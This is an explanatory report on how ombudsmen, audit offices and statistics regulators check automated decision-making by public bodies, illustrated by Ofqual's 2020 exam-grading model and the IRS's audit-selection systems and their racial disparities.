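# Independent bodies auditing automated decision-making by public regulators

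## Automated decisions in regulation and the bodies that check them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision, or to produce a score or recommendation that largely settles it. Public regulators are authorities that license, inspect, approve or penalise people and firms. They include tax authorities and agencies that check benefit claims, which also check whether people follow rules and penalise breaches. Regulators use automated decision-making to choose which restaurants to visit, which tax returns to question and which applications to refuse. An oversight body, such as an ombudsman or a national audit office, is an institution outside the regulator's chain of command that examines the regulator's decisions and reports on them.

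US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in their 2025 inventory and labelled 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). That count covers all federal work, not only regulation. A list of AI systems can also leave out the simple calculation programs that settle many routine cases, so the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) recommends in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that agencies disclose every type of automated system they use, "from simple calculators to machine learning".

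### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest kind of automation applies fixed rules. A programmer turns the conditions in a statute into instructions, and the same facts always produce the same answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), written for Australian federal agencies, gives the example of a system that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. A licensing program that rejects every renewal filed after the deadline works the same way. If the law changes and nobody updates the code, the system makes the same error in every affected case.

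A statistical risk score is calculated from past cases. Suppose a food-safety agency has ten years of inspection results. A model identifies features associated with violations, such as earlier breaches or a long gap since the last visit, and gives each restaurant a score. Inspectors then visit the highest-scoring restaurants first. The score is not formally a decision, but it largely determines who gets inspected. *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, describes the use of such tools to monitor compliance, detect likely breaches, choose subjects for inspection or audit, and gather evidence.

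An official might use a language model to summarise a 400-page safety file before ruling on a licence, and a summary that omits the one failed test can change the ruling. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* records objections to this use from witnesses before a Senate committee. The computer scientist Jie Lu pointed out that generative AI can give different outputs for the same input. Castlepoint Systems, a software company, argued that language models should not be used in regulatory decisions that could harm someone, because people cannot easily contest reasoning that nobody can trace.

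Software may make a regulator's decision alone, recommend one, supply commentary on the law, prepare a preliminary assessment, or only collect facts. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is narrower, restricting decisions about a person that involve no meaningful human participation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The broader definition, which includes all these roles, is more useful to an auditor because an official's signature reveals little about how a decision was reached. In Australia, for instance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) requires a law that authorises automation to name a person with ultimate responsibility. Such a law usually treats the system's decisions as that person's own, so a minister can be the legal maker of thousands of decisions without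 seeing any of them.

It matters whether a person has the legal and practical power to replace an automated result, known as a human override. Assessors in Australia's aged-care system do not have this power, even when they judge the result clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### Why individual appeals do not suffice

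Most people who receive an adverse decision have some right to challenge it, but few do. The Independent reported that drivers in London lodged 47,935 appeals against traffic penalties in 2024–25, roughly one for every 200 notices, and won 49.4 per cent of them. In Scotland, Highland Council's *Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs) issued* (2026) lists 198 formal appeals since July 2018, or 0.16 per cent of penalties. Officers on foot issue many such penalties, so these figures reflect mass enforcement in general more than automation. Drivers with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the London success rate cannot be applied to all penalties, though some that nobody appealed may also be wrong.

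*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for ACUS by Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), explains why appeals give a distorted sample of an agency's decisions. People appeal the cases they expect to win, and many lack the money or the lawyer to bring a good one. Often only the person who lost may appeal, so a benefit or licence granted by mistake is rarely reviewed. The report cites an earlier study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals in which the error rate among unappealed cases was indistinguishable from the rate among all cases.

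A successful appeal also tends to correct only the case at hand. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal, which hears traffic appeals for Wales and for England outside London, allowed 7,152 appeals in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). The enforcing authorities had not contested 4,831 of these, about two thirds. Sometimes this is because the motorist has produced new evidence, but whatever the reason, the penalty is cancelled and nobody has to ask whether the same fault affects others. When an authority does contest an appeal, the adjudicator weighs the two sides' evidence and applies the law, with no discretion to go further. Ho and colleagues report a similar pattern at the US Social Security Administration, which had learned by the early 2000s that its judges' decisions kept being sent back for largely the same reasons, and that this had not significantly changed how the judges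 decided.

Some errors cannot be detected from any single file. For example, a risk score might send inspectors to 150 of 1,000 shops with foreign-born owners and 50 of 1,000 shops with native-born owners, even though violations are equally common in both groups. Each inspected shop's file would contain a valid inspection order and a correctly calculated score. The threefold difference would appear only when someone compared the files across both groups, which no shopkeeper can do. Many shopkeepers could not appeal anyway, because the law often does not let them challenge the choice to inspect.

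### What an audit asks

An audit is an examination of a system and its decisions against stated criteria, based on evidence the auditor has checked. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes it as a thorough evaluation of an organisation's procedures, processes, records and activities. Researchers also use the word for an experiment in which they change one input, such as the owner's postcode, hold the rest of the file constant and see whether the score changes. A regulator's system needs both kinds of audit, because an experiment on the software does not show what officials do with its output.

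Whether software makes bias easier to deal with is disputed. Professor Anton van den Hengel argued before the Parliament of Australia that bias in machines is more transparent than bias in people and easier to correct. A research centre on automated decision-making answered that attempts to control bias at the level of outputs had not yet proved effective. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor can test a program with ten thousand altered files, which would be impractical with a human official, and still not know how to correct any bias the test reveals.

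The auditor judges the system against public-interest criteria. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for legality, fairness, rationality, transparency and accuracy. Regulation needs some further standards, because regulators exist to achieve more than correct paperwork and they impose burdens on people who have done nothing wrong. Seven criteria cover all of these standards.

The first questions are whether a statute permits the regulator to automate the decision and whether the code applies the law now in force. These are hardest to answer where a statute says that an official "may" refuse, or must judge whether an applicant is "fit and proper". In *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (2025), Sacher and Santow, of the University of Technology Sydney, argue that software should be kept out of such discretionary choices except in exceptional circumstances.

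To assess accuracy, the auditor asks how often results are wrong, in which direction and for whom. Sacher and Santow want error rates for the groups most likely to suffer as well as for the whole population. If the error rate is 20 per cent for a tenth of the population and just over 3 per cent for everyone else, the overall rate is still only 5 per cent.

Equal treatment is separate from accuracy, since a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat similar cases differently. It depends on whether similar people and firms get similar results and, where one group fares worse, whether a lawful reason explains the gap.

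An automated decision should come with clear reasons and a workable way to challenge it. The person affected should be able to understand why the decision was made, and a specialist should be able to verify that explanation. The person should also know that software played a part and be able to reach someone with the power to change the result. ACUS recommends that enforcement notices specify whether an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for the action.

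Proportionate burden is the time, money and worry the system imposes on people who complied, relative to its benefits. The last criterion is whether the system achieves the regulator's purpose, such as making food safer. A score can predict violations very well and still fail this criterion if the violations it finds are missing certificates while inspectors don't visit the dangerous kitchens.

These criteria can conflict. For example, a regulator might oversee 10,000 restaurants, 1,000 of which are breaking the rules, and use a risk score that works reasonably well.

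| Restaurants inspected, from the top of the list | Violators found | Compliant restaurants visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 800 | 2,200 |

The longer list catches 300 more violators but also sends inspectors to 1,700 more restaurants that did nothing wrong. Neither cut-off is a mistake. The extra visits may be worthwhile if the violations cause food poisoning, but probably aren't if they concern the size of the lettering on a menu. An auditor can count the violators caught and the compliant restaurants inspected, but those counts don't determine which cut-off is right. The auditor can also establish who chose the cut-off, under what authority, and whether the regulator recorded a reason.

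### Who does the checking

ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) describes how agencies review their own decisions, looking for systemic problems as well as errors in single cases. However, an agency can use such a programme for other purposes. Ho and colleagues cite a 1984 ruling in which a federal court criticised a Social Security review programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that the agency had used it to cut approvals. They also note that outside reviewers are more independent but usually know less about the work.

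Outside bodies differ mainly in whom they answer to and in their access rights, the legal powers to obtain records, data, code, testimony or a working copy of a system. Details vary by country, but the usual pattern is this:

| Body | Whom it answers to | What it can usually demand | Can it compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Parliament, as a rule | Case files, explanations, staff testimony | No. It recommends and publishes |
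| National audit office | The legislature | Records and data from any body it audits | Seldom. It reports to those who control the budget |
| Inspector general | The agency's head and the legislature | Nearly all of one agency's records | No. It can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| Advisory board | The regulator or minister who appointed it | Often only what the regulator chooses to share | No, though a law may oblige the regulator to consult it |
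| Body set over regulators | A minister or the legislature | Performance data, policies, samples of cases | Sometimes, for example by taking a decision to court |

An ombudsman starts from complaints. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* lists considering complaints impartially and influencing systemic improvement among the office's main tasks. Like appeals, complaints come only from people who noticed something wrong and had the energy to pursue it. An ombudsman can address this gap through an own-motion investigation, which it opens on its own initiative. National audit offices, also called supreme audit institutions, generally choose their own subjects and can compare several agencies at once. An inspector general knows a single agency from the inside, which helps with obscure systems but leaves the office closer to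 the people it examines.

A body can be independent of the regulator it audits without being independent of the government. Caputo recounts that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended Congress's ability to protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. A new US body that audits regulators would therefore probably answer to the same president as the regulators, unless Congress placed it in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, the national audit office.

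Binding orders mostly come from courts, legislatures and ministers, and in Europe also from data-protection authorities. An oversight body that cannot issue them depends on publicity and on others' willingness to act on its findings.

### Before use, during use and after harm

A bad automated system is easiest to stop before it is used. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) describes Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment covering rights, fairness and accountability when they deploy an automated decision system. Sacher and Santow propose a stricter requirement of independent review and approval for Australia. Under either approach, the reviewer sees plans and test results but no actual decisions.

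Once a system is in use, there are actual decisions to audit, and its performance can drift over time as the law, the population, the data or the software changes. The Law Council of Australia has called for random audits by humans at this stage, and most serious proposals for continuing oversight also rely on repeated sampling. Repeated sampling requires adequate records. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to improve its recording of AI use by the outside experts who evaluate projects for EU funds (*Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026). Caputo proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system with its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their tools.

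Reviews carried out after harm has occurred have the most evidence to draw on but the least power to prevent harm. Examples include the Commonwealth Ombudsman's August 2025 report on automatic cancellations of income support, which the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* summarises, and the inquiries that followed Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme. Investigators have to reconstruct what the software did to particular people on particular dates, which may be impossible if the agency overwrote the old version of the program or discarded the data it used.

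## England's 2020 exam grades and the statistics regulator's review

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which universities use to select students. Ofqual, England's public exam regulator, designed a statistical model to award grades instead. The exam boards, which normally mark the papers, ran the model under Ofqual's rules.

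The simplest alternative was to award the grades teachers had submitted, which were those they thought each pupil most likely to have achieved. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the technical report on the model, explains why the regulator did not. The teachers' estimates were generous, and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Some schools were also more generous than others, so equally able pupils might have received different grades. Ministers had directed Ofqual to keep overall results close to those of earlier years, as far as possible. Ofqual also has a statutory objective to keep grades comparable over time, as evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) sets out.

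### How the model set grades

Teachers also ranked their pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. For most pupils, the model used this ranking instead of the teacher's grade. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, and the exam boards assigned those grades in rank order.

The calculation started from the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years. Ofqual then adjusted these for prior attainment, meaning how well the pupils had done in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. A national table showed what share of pupils with a given level of GCSE results had gone on to achieve each A-level grade. From that table Ofqual predicted results for the school's past pupils and for its current ones, and the gap between the two predictions showed how much stronger or weaker the new class was. For each grade, the formula in Ofqual's report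 is:

P = c + r × (q − p)

P is the share of this year's class that should receive that grade or better, and c is the share of the school's past pupils who did. The national table supplies p, the prediction for the past pupils, and q, the prediction for the current ones. The factor r is the proportion of pupils with a GCSE record in the past group or the current one, whichever is lower. It shrinks the adjustment because some pupils have no record.

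Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for biology. Over the previous three years it entered 60, of whom none got an A*, 3 got an A, 9 a B and 18 a C. This year's pupils have slightly better GCSEs than their predecessors, and r is 0.9.

| | A* | A or better | B or better | C or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past results (c) | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Prediction for past pupils (p) | 2% | 10% | 28% | 56% |
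| Prediction for current pupils (q) | 3% | 12% | 32% | 60% |
| Share of this year's class (P) | 0.9% | 6.8% | 23.6% | 53.6% |
| Pupils out of 20, rounded | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

The class receives one A. Its teachers expected two pupils to get an A, including Maya, but they ranked her second, so she gets a B. Her own GCSE results barely affect this, because they count only as part of the class's overall profile. She misses the A because the school's past pupils did worse than pupils with similar GCSEs elsewhere. Of those past pupils, 5 per cent got an A, compared with the 10 per cent predicted by the national table, and the formula applies that shortfall to Maya's class. If 15 per cent had got an A and everything else were the same, the class would have received three As, including one for Maya.

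Finally, the exam boards placed all pupils on one notional mark scale and set a national cut-off for each grade. This could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary, such as Maya, but it gave the boards no new information about her.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are weak evidence of how the next pupil will do. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the current entry and the total past entry, an average that stays low if either number is low. Below 5, the model used the teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, it blended them with the statistical prediction, and above 15 it used only the prediction. The harmonic mean for Maya's class is 30. For a class of 3 at a school that had entered 9 pupils in the previous three years, it is 4.5, so a pupil in Maya's position there would have kept her A.

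This exemption was statistically reasonable, but it heavily favoured some subjects. In Latin, 72.4 per cent of schools had classes small enough for the full exemption, and the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, the figures were 9.1 per cent and 0.2 points. Ofqual had considered lowering other grades to compensate, but rejected the idea because pupils in large classes would have received lower grades to offset the generous ones given to pupils in small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Ofqual observed that such changes differ between types of school every year, but the exemption probably contributed because teachers' grades were so generous.

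### What Ofqual's tests measured

Ofqual did test its model before using it. It predicted the 2019 grades from earlier years' data and compared the predictions with the grades pupils had actually achieved. These are some of the results for A levels:

| Subject | Exactly right | Right to within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
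| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics alone, the model would have given about 33,000 of the 83,898 candidates a different grade from the one they earned. In its summary, Ofqual emphasised that in 51 of 55 subjects the model had placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their actual result. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten entrants in a subject, on the reasoning that they would get special treatment anyway. With every school included, the count falls to 41 subjects, according to Ofqual's data.

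Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so in its tests it ranked pupils by the marks they went on to achieve. In 2020 teachers had to estimate the order. A week before A-level results came out, the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment 2020 exams in UK* (2020) warned that teachers' rankings were uncertain, particularly for pupils in the middle. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. True accuracy in large classes was therefore probably lower than the tests suggested, but nobody can measure it because the exams never took place.

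Ofqual defended the figures by comparing them with ordinary marking. In a normal year, the chance that a pupil receives the grade a senior examiner would have given falls in a similar range. The comparison is fair on how often errors happen, but pupils in 2020 could not challenge an error in the usual way, by having a second examiner review the script, because there were no scripts.

Ofqual compared 11 candidate models. A variant that relied less on past results where past classes were small was more accurate than the model Ofqual used in all eight subjects in the main comparison, though by less than two percentage points. Ofqual preferred the model it used because its errors were less closely related to the make-up of a school, such as the proportion of girls or of pupils with special educational needs. An auditor may disagree with that trade-off but can see from the report that Ofqual made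 it and why.

A-level results came out on 13 August 2020. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1 per cent were lower than the teacher's grade, 58.7 per cent were the same and 2.2 per cent were higher. Ofqual reported in its summary that 96.4 per cent were within one grade of the teacher's, which was correct, but one grade can decide a university place. About 25,000 were at least two grades lower than the teacher's. National results still rose, with the share at A or above up 2.4 percentage points on 2019, so the anger was about individual results rather than national ones.

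On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each pupil's final grade was the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar models and dropped them too.

### The offer of outside experts

The Royal Statistical Society, a professional body for statisticians, had written to Ofqual in April to warn of the difficulties ahead, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. It was concerned that Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few members who worked neither for the government nor for an exam regulator, past or present. It offered two of its Fellows, the statisticians Guy Nason and Paula Williamson. Ofqual replied that it could consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

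The Society accepted that advisers should not give a running commentary on a group's work, but it objected to restrictions on what they could discuss afterwards. In a letter to Ofqual, the Society's president and one of its vice-presidents, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), argued that the agreement would have stopped the Fellows discussing the choice of model for five years. As they read it, an adviser could not have revealed who set the limit on grade inflation, or whether that limit suited the statistical task, unless Ofqual had published the information. They had also asked whether the group would keep minutes that the public could request, so that dissenting views went on record. The Society sent these questions on 13 May and received a reply on 3 July, which Ashby and Witherspoon considered too general to count as an answer.

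Ofqual rejected this account. Its chair, Roger Taylor, maintained in a public letter that the agreement protected only confidential information shared within the group and left members free to comment on the model once its details were public (Ofqual, 2020). He called such terms "a normal and entirely ethical mechanism" that let people speak freely and examine confidential data. He added that the Society's complaint called into question the reputations of the experts who had agreed to take part. Ofqual published the agreement with the letter.

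The two sides were partly talking about different information. As Taylor pointed out, an adviser who had signed could have criticised the published formula on results day. But the formula does not show which alternatives ministers ruled out or which objections an advisory group raised without success. The Society was right that the agreement would have kept that information private unless Ofqual released it, and an auditor needs it to establish who was responsible for a decision. Ofqual had good grounds for protecting pupils' data and preventing early leaks. A narrower agreement could have done both while letting advisers discuss the choice of model from results day. Disputes elsewhere have concerned legal access to source code, but the difficulty here was that experts who could have seen the work might not have been free to discuss it.

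Other outsiders also had little chance to comment on the final design. Ofqual's board decided in May to consult the exam boards on the last details but not the public, according to minutes reported by Tes, an education magazine. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* explained that the regulator withheld the precise model until results day because schools might otherwise have worked out their results early. According to Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2020), Lord Watson, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, had warned of serious flaws two weeks before A-level results. If so, the warning left little time to build an alternative.

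### The statistics regulator's review

The Office for Statistics Regulation checks whether official statistics in the United Kingdom meet a Code of Practice. On 12 August 2020, the day before England's exam results, it said that regulating public bodies' operational use of models was not part of its role. Two days later, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked it to review the exam models and the process that produced them. By 18 August it had agreed to the society's request, according to AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020).

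The Office for Statistics Regulation published its review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, in March 2021. It covered all four UK nations and the whole process, from the ministers' instructions to the plans for appeals. Its evidence included meetings with the exam regulators and publicly available documents, which can show how the regulators reached their choices but not whether a particular pupil received the wrong grade.

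The reviewers judged the models by the Code's three principles: trustworthiness (openness and the organisations behind the models), quality (data, methods and checks) and value (whether the models served the public good). From these the Office drew three conditions for public confidence. First, developers should be open about a model's aims and limits. Second, they should involve a full range of experts and check both data and results. Third, they should ask whether a model is the right approach, test whether the people affected find it acceptable, and make the grounds for appeal clear.

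The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had checked results thoroughly in the aggregate but had done little human review of individual results before publishing them, relying on appeals to catch problems. The Office considered objections to grades far below a teacher's estimate predictable, and concluded that quality assurance should have covered such cases. In England, a computer could in principle have listed the roughly 25,000 grades that had fallen by at least two steps, and staff could have examined a sample. Tests of public acceptability similarly concentrated on how grades would be calculated rather than on how the calculation would affect individuals.

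The findings on openness were milder. The regulators had communicated a great deal, but they had not fully explained how uncertain the results were or published the full method in advance. The Office accepted some of their reasons, including the short timetable and the risk that schools would change their estimates if they knew the method. It also found "limited professional statistical consensus" behind the models, because the regulators had drawn mainly on experts in education and qualifications. A wider range of external technical critics might have produced more agreement, though time was short.

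The review also addressed the complaint that the models had penalised poorer pupils. The regulators' analyses had shown that gaps between groups did not widen, and the Office for Statistics Regulation treated the belief that they had widened as a main cause of public anger. In England, Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments were larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, but larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. A stable average gap is also compatible with Maya's complaint, because a strong pupil can be denied a grade on account of her school even when poorer pupils as a group fare no worse than before.

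The review's scope excluded whether any regulator had performed well or badly, although the Office concluded that all the teams had acted with integrity. It also excluded individual results, how ministers should have awarded grades, and whether the models complied with other laws. Of the seven criteria for an audit, the review dealt mainly with clear reasons, the means of challenge and the quality of testing. It did not address lawfulness or produce its own error rate.

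### What the review could still change

The review began after the calculated grades had been withdrawn, so it could not affect them. Public protest had already secured a remedy for pupils within days. The review also came too late for the following year. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reported that the Office first planned to publish in September 2020. In November, the Office postponed the report to the new year so that it could work out how to bring about improvements. In January 2021, two months before publication, the education secretary announced that the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

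For future public-sector models, the Office for Statistics Regulation recommended joint leadership by the government's heads of analysis and digital work, a directory of guidance, and clear accountability for both the person who commissions a model and the team that develops it. It also recommended that bodies developing advanced models of high public value consult the National Statistician, the government's chief adviser on statistics. The last recommendation could have brought independent statisticians into Ofqual's work in April 2020, if Ofqual had been willing to follow it.

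The Office for Statistics Regulation then turned its findings into guidance. It identified 41 lessons and tested them on QCovid, a model that the health service used to decide whom to add to the list of people most at risk from the virus, and which the public accepted more readily. The Office's *Guidance for Models* (2022) applies to any model whose output informs decisions or policy, from simple regressions to machine learning, and includes a checklist that developers complete themselves. The checklist may prompt them to look for predictable complaints, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to see the model or give anyone the power to stop it.

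Ofqual did more for independent checking by separately arranging to share its data with outside researchers. Taylor's letter had raised the possibility of opening the full data set to them through the national statistics office's secure service. By December 2020 this had become a joint project with the education ministry, the schools inspectorate and the university admissions service, and Ofqual's *Data Sharing Advisory Committee minutes* (2020) list independent outside research as one of its two aims. The project also produced official research, including *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021). The secure service protects pupils' identities by controlling access to the data, so researchers can test other ways of awarding the grades and publish their conclusions.

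## How the US tax authority chooses whom to audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, audits only a small share of the returns it receives. In an audit, officials examine one taxpayer's return, usually by post. They ask for documents that support a claim and generally disallow the claim if no reply arrives in time.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014, of which the IRS had audited 780,627, or 0.53 per cent. The selection software had no information about race, yet the researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The journal version (2025) gives the same range. Much of the gap came from the kind of error the IRS had chosen to pursue, so even a perfectly accurate system with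 the same target would have produced unequal results.

### How the software ranks returns

One of several systems the IRS uses to select returns for audit is the Discriminant Index Function, a formula dating from 1969 that scores individual returns for their audit potential. According to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection Models* (2025), a machine-learning model then suggests which items on the high-scoring returns to examine, a job that employees used to do. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog inside the same department as the IRS, published the report.

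A different system, the Dependent Database, selects most audits of people who claim refundable tax credits. The best known of these credits is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. If the credit exceeds the tax a claimant owes, the government pays the difference. About 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed it in 2014, and the average credit was $2,122. Claimants with children receive more, but they must be related to the child and have lived with the child for more than half the year.

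The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits Could Better Address Equity* (2024) describes how the Dependent Database works. The software first applies fixed rules, such as checking whether two people have claimed the same child. It also compares each return with child-support records and with a Social Security file that links newborn children to their parents. A second program scores the flagged returns by how likely an audit is to change them. The IRS audits the highest-scoring returns first and continues down the list until it has filled its planned workload. No official reviews the individual choices, and the IRS usually withholds the refund until the audit ends.

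### Estimating race from names and addresses

Because the IRS does not record race, nobody could simply compare audit rates. Elzayn and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Mortgage applications showed how common each first name was among Black people and among others, and census data did the same for surnames and neighbourhoods. Bayes' rule combines these facts, and in terms of odds it reads:

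odds that the taxpayer is Black = starting odds × f × s × g

Black people make up 12.2 per cent of the population, which gives starting odds of about 0.139. The other terms are how many times more common the taxpayer's first name (f), surname (s) and neighbourhood (g) are among Black people than among everyone else. If these are 3, 2 and 4, the odds are 0.139 × 24, or about 3.3, which is a 77 per cent probability that the taxpayer is Black.

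Multiplying the terms assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. The researchers accepted that this assumption is probably false, but they got similar results from other methods, including one that used the neighbourhood alone.

They then used the probabilities to calculate the gap in audit rates in two ways. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 taxpayers each. Everyone in the first has an 80 per cent probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 20 of them. Everyone in the second has a 20 per cent probability, and the IRS audits 8.

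The first method, the probabilistic estimator, counts each person as partly Black and partly not. The estimated Black audit rate is (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8) ÷ 1,000, or 1.76 per cent. The same calculation for other taxpayers gives 1.04 per cent, so the estimated gap is 0.72 percentage points. The second method, the linear estimator, draws a straight line through the two groups' audit rates and extends it to probabilities of zero and 100 per cent. The audit rate rises by 1.2 percentage points as the probability rises by 60, so the estimated gap is 2 percentage points.

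Elzayn and colleagues proved how each result relates to the true gap, D, in a large population:

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

Y is 1 if the IRS audited the taxpayer and 0 otherwise, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, and b is the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability, perhaps because they are poorer. When both are positive, the first estimate is too low and the second too high, so the true gap lies between them.

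To check whether both were positive, the team matched tax records to about 2.5 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral register includes voters' self-reported race. Both were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. The team could not confirm that the second was positive among people who did not claim the EITC, so the upper limit is less secure for that group.

Nationally, the probabilistic method gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear method gave a gap of 1.34 points. The team found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

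Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. The researchers attributed only 20 to 21 per cent of the gap to this difference in claiming, and 70 to 73 per cent to unequal audit rates among claimants. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Other reasonable methods of calculation put the second share anywhere from 32 to 83 per cent. GAO's report gives it as 78 per cent, a figure from a January 2023 working paper.

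### Random audits as a source of truth

One possible explanation is that Black claimants under-report more tax. Testing this requires information about people the IRS did not audit, which ordinary audit records do not contain. This is the selective labels problem, in which a regulator learns the truth only about the cases it chose to examine. If the IRS mostly audits claims involving children, its records will contain many errors about children and few about builders' accounts. A model trained on those records may then recommend more audits of the same kind, even if errors of other kinds are common but undiscovered.

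The IRS partly solves this problem with its National Research Program, which selects returns at random and examines them almost line by line. The program samples some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others, so researchers weight the results. Because the IRS does not choose these returns on suspicion, the results show how common each type of error is among all taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues combined 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They found that among EITC claimants who had under-reported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

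Random audits are an imperfect measure of what people owe because examiners miss some errors. The IRS's adjustment for undetected errors raises its estimate of the tax that individuals under-report from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to a separate 2024 GAO report. Elzayn and colleagues expected this to matter little for their results, since earlier research had found the missed errors concentrated among people with the highest incomes.

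### Faulty returns and missing dollars

An accurate system can select quite different people depending on its target. Suppose the IRS can audit two of these four returns:

| Return | Chance of an error | Tax missing if there is an error | Expected missing tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt claiming a credit for her nephew | 90% | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Father claiming a credit for two children | 80% | $3,000 | $2,400 |
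| Self-employed builder | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Shop owner | 40% | $15,000 | $6,000 |

If the IRS wants to find as many faulty returns as possible, it should audit the aunt and the father. On average, it will find 1.7 faulty returns and $4,200 in missing tax. If it wants to find as much missing tax as possible, it should audit the builder and the shop owner, for an average of 0.9 faulty returns and $16,000. The probabilities and the quality of the predictions are the same in both cases.

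According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS has historically used an algorithm that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) describes a more recent pilot of a machine-learning model for selecting individual returns, which found more tax per hour of work but also led to more audits that left the return unchanged. By early 2025 the agency had not decided whether to use the model.

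The racial gap turned mainly on a related choice, which was whether to pursue over-claimed credits or all missing tax. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who are ineligible for credits. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other targets, keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at 1.45 per cent. They ranked returns first by the errors that examiners had actually found, as if the IRS could predict perfectly, and then by the predictions of a model. These are the resulting audit rates, estimated by the probabilistic method:

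| How returns are selected | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest over-claimed credits, perfect prediction | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest over-claimed credits, model's prediction | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most missing tax of any kind, perfect prediction | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most missing tax of any kind, model's prediction | 0.45% | 1.71% |

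People with substantial business income left the largest sums off their returns, hiding so much of it that they appeared to qualify for the EITC. These people were disproportionately non-Black. Mistaken claims for children were more common among Black claimants. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates probably contribute, because someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim the credit for that child.

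Prediction errors also seem to have widened the gap. When credits were the target, the model's predictions produced a larger gap than perfect prediction did. One likely reason is that birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father, which makes valid claims harder to confirm.

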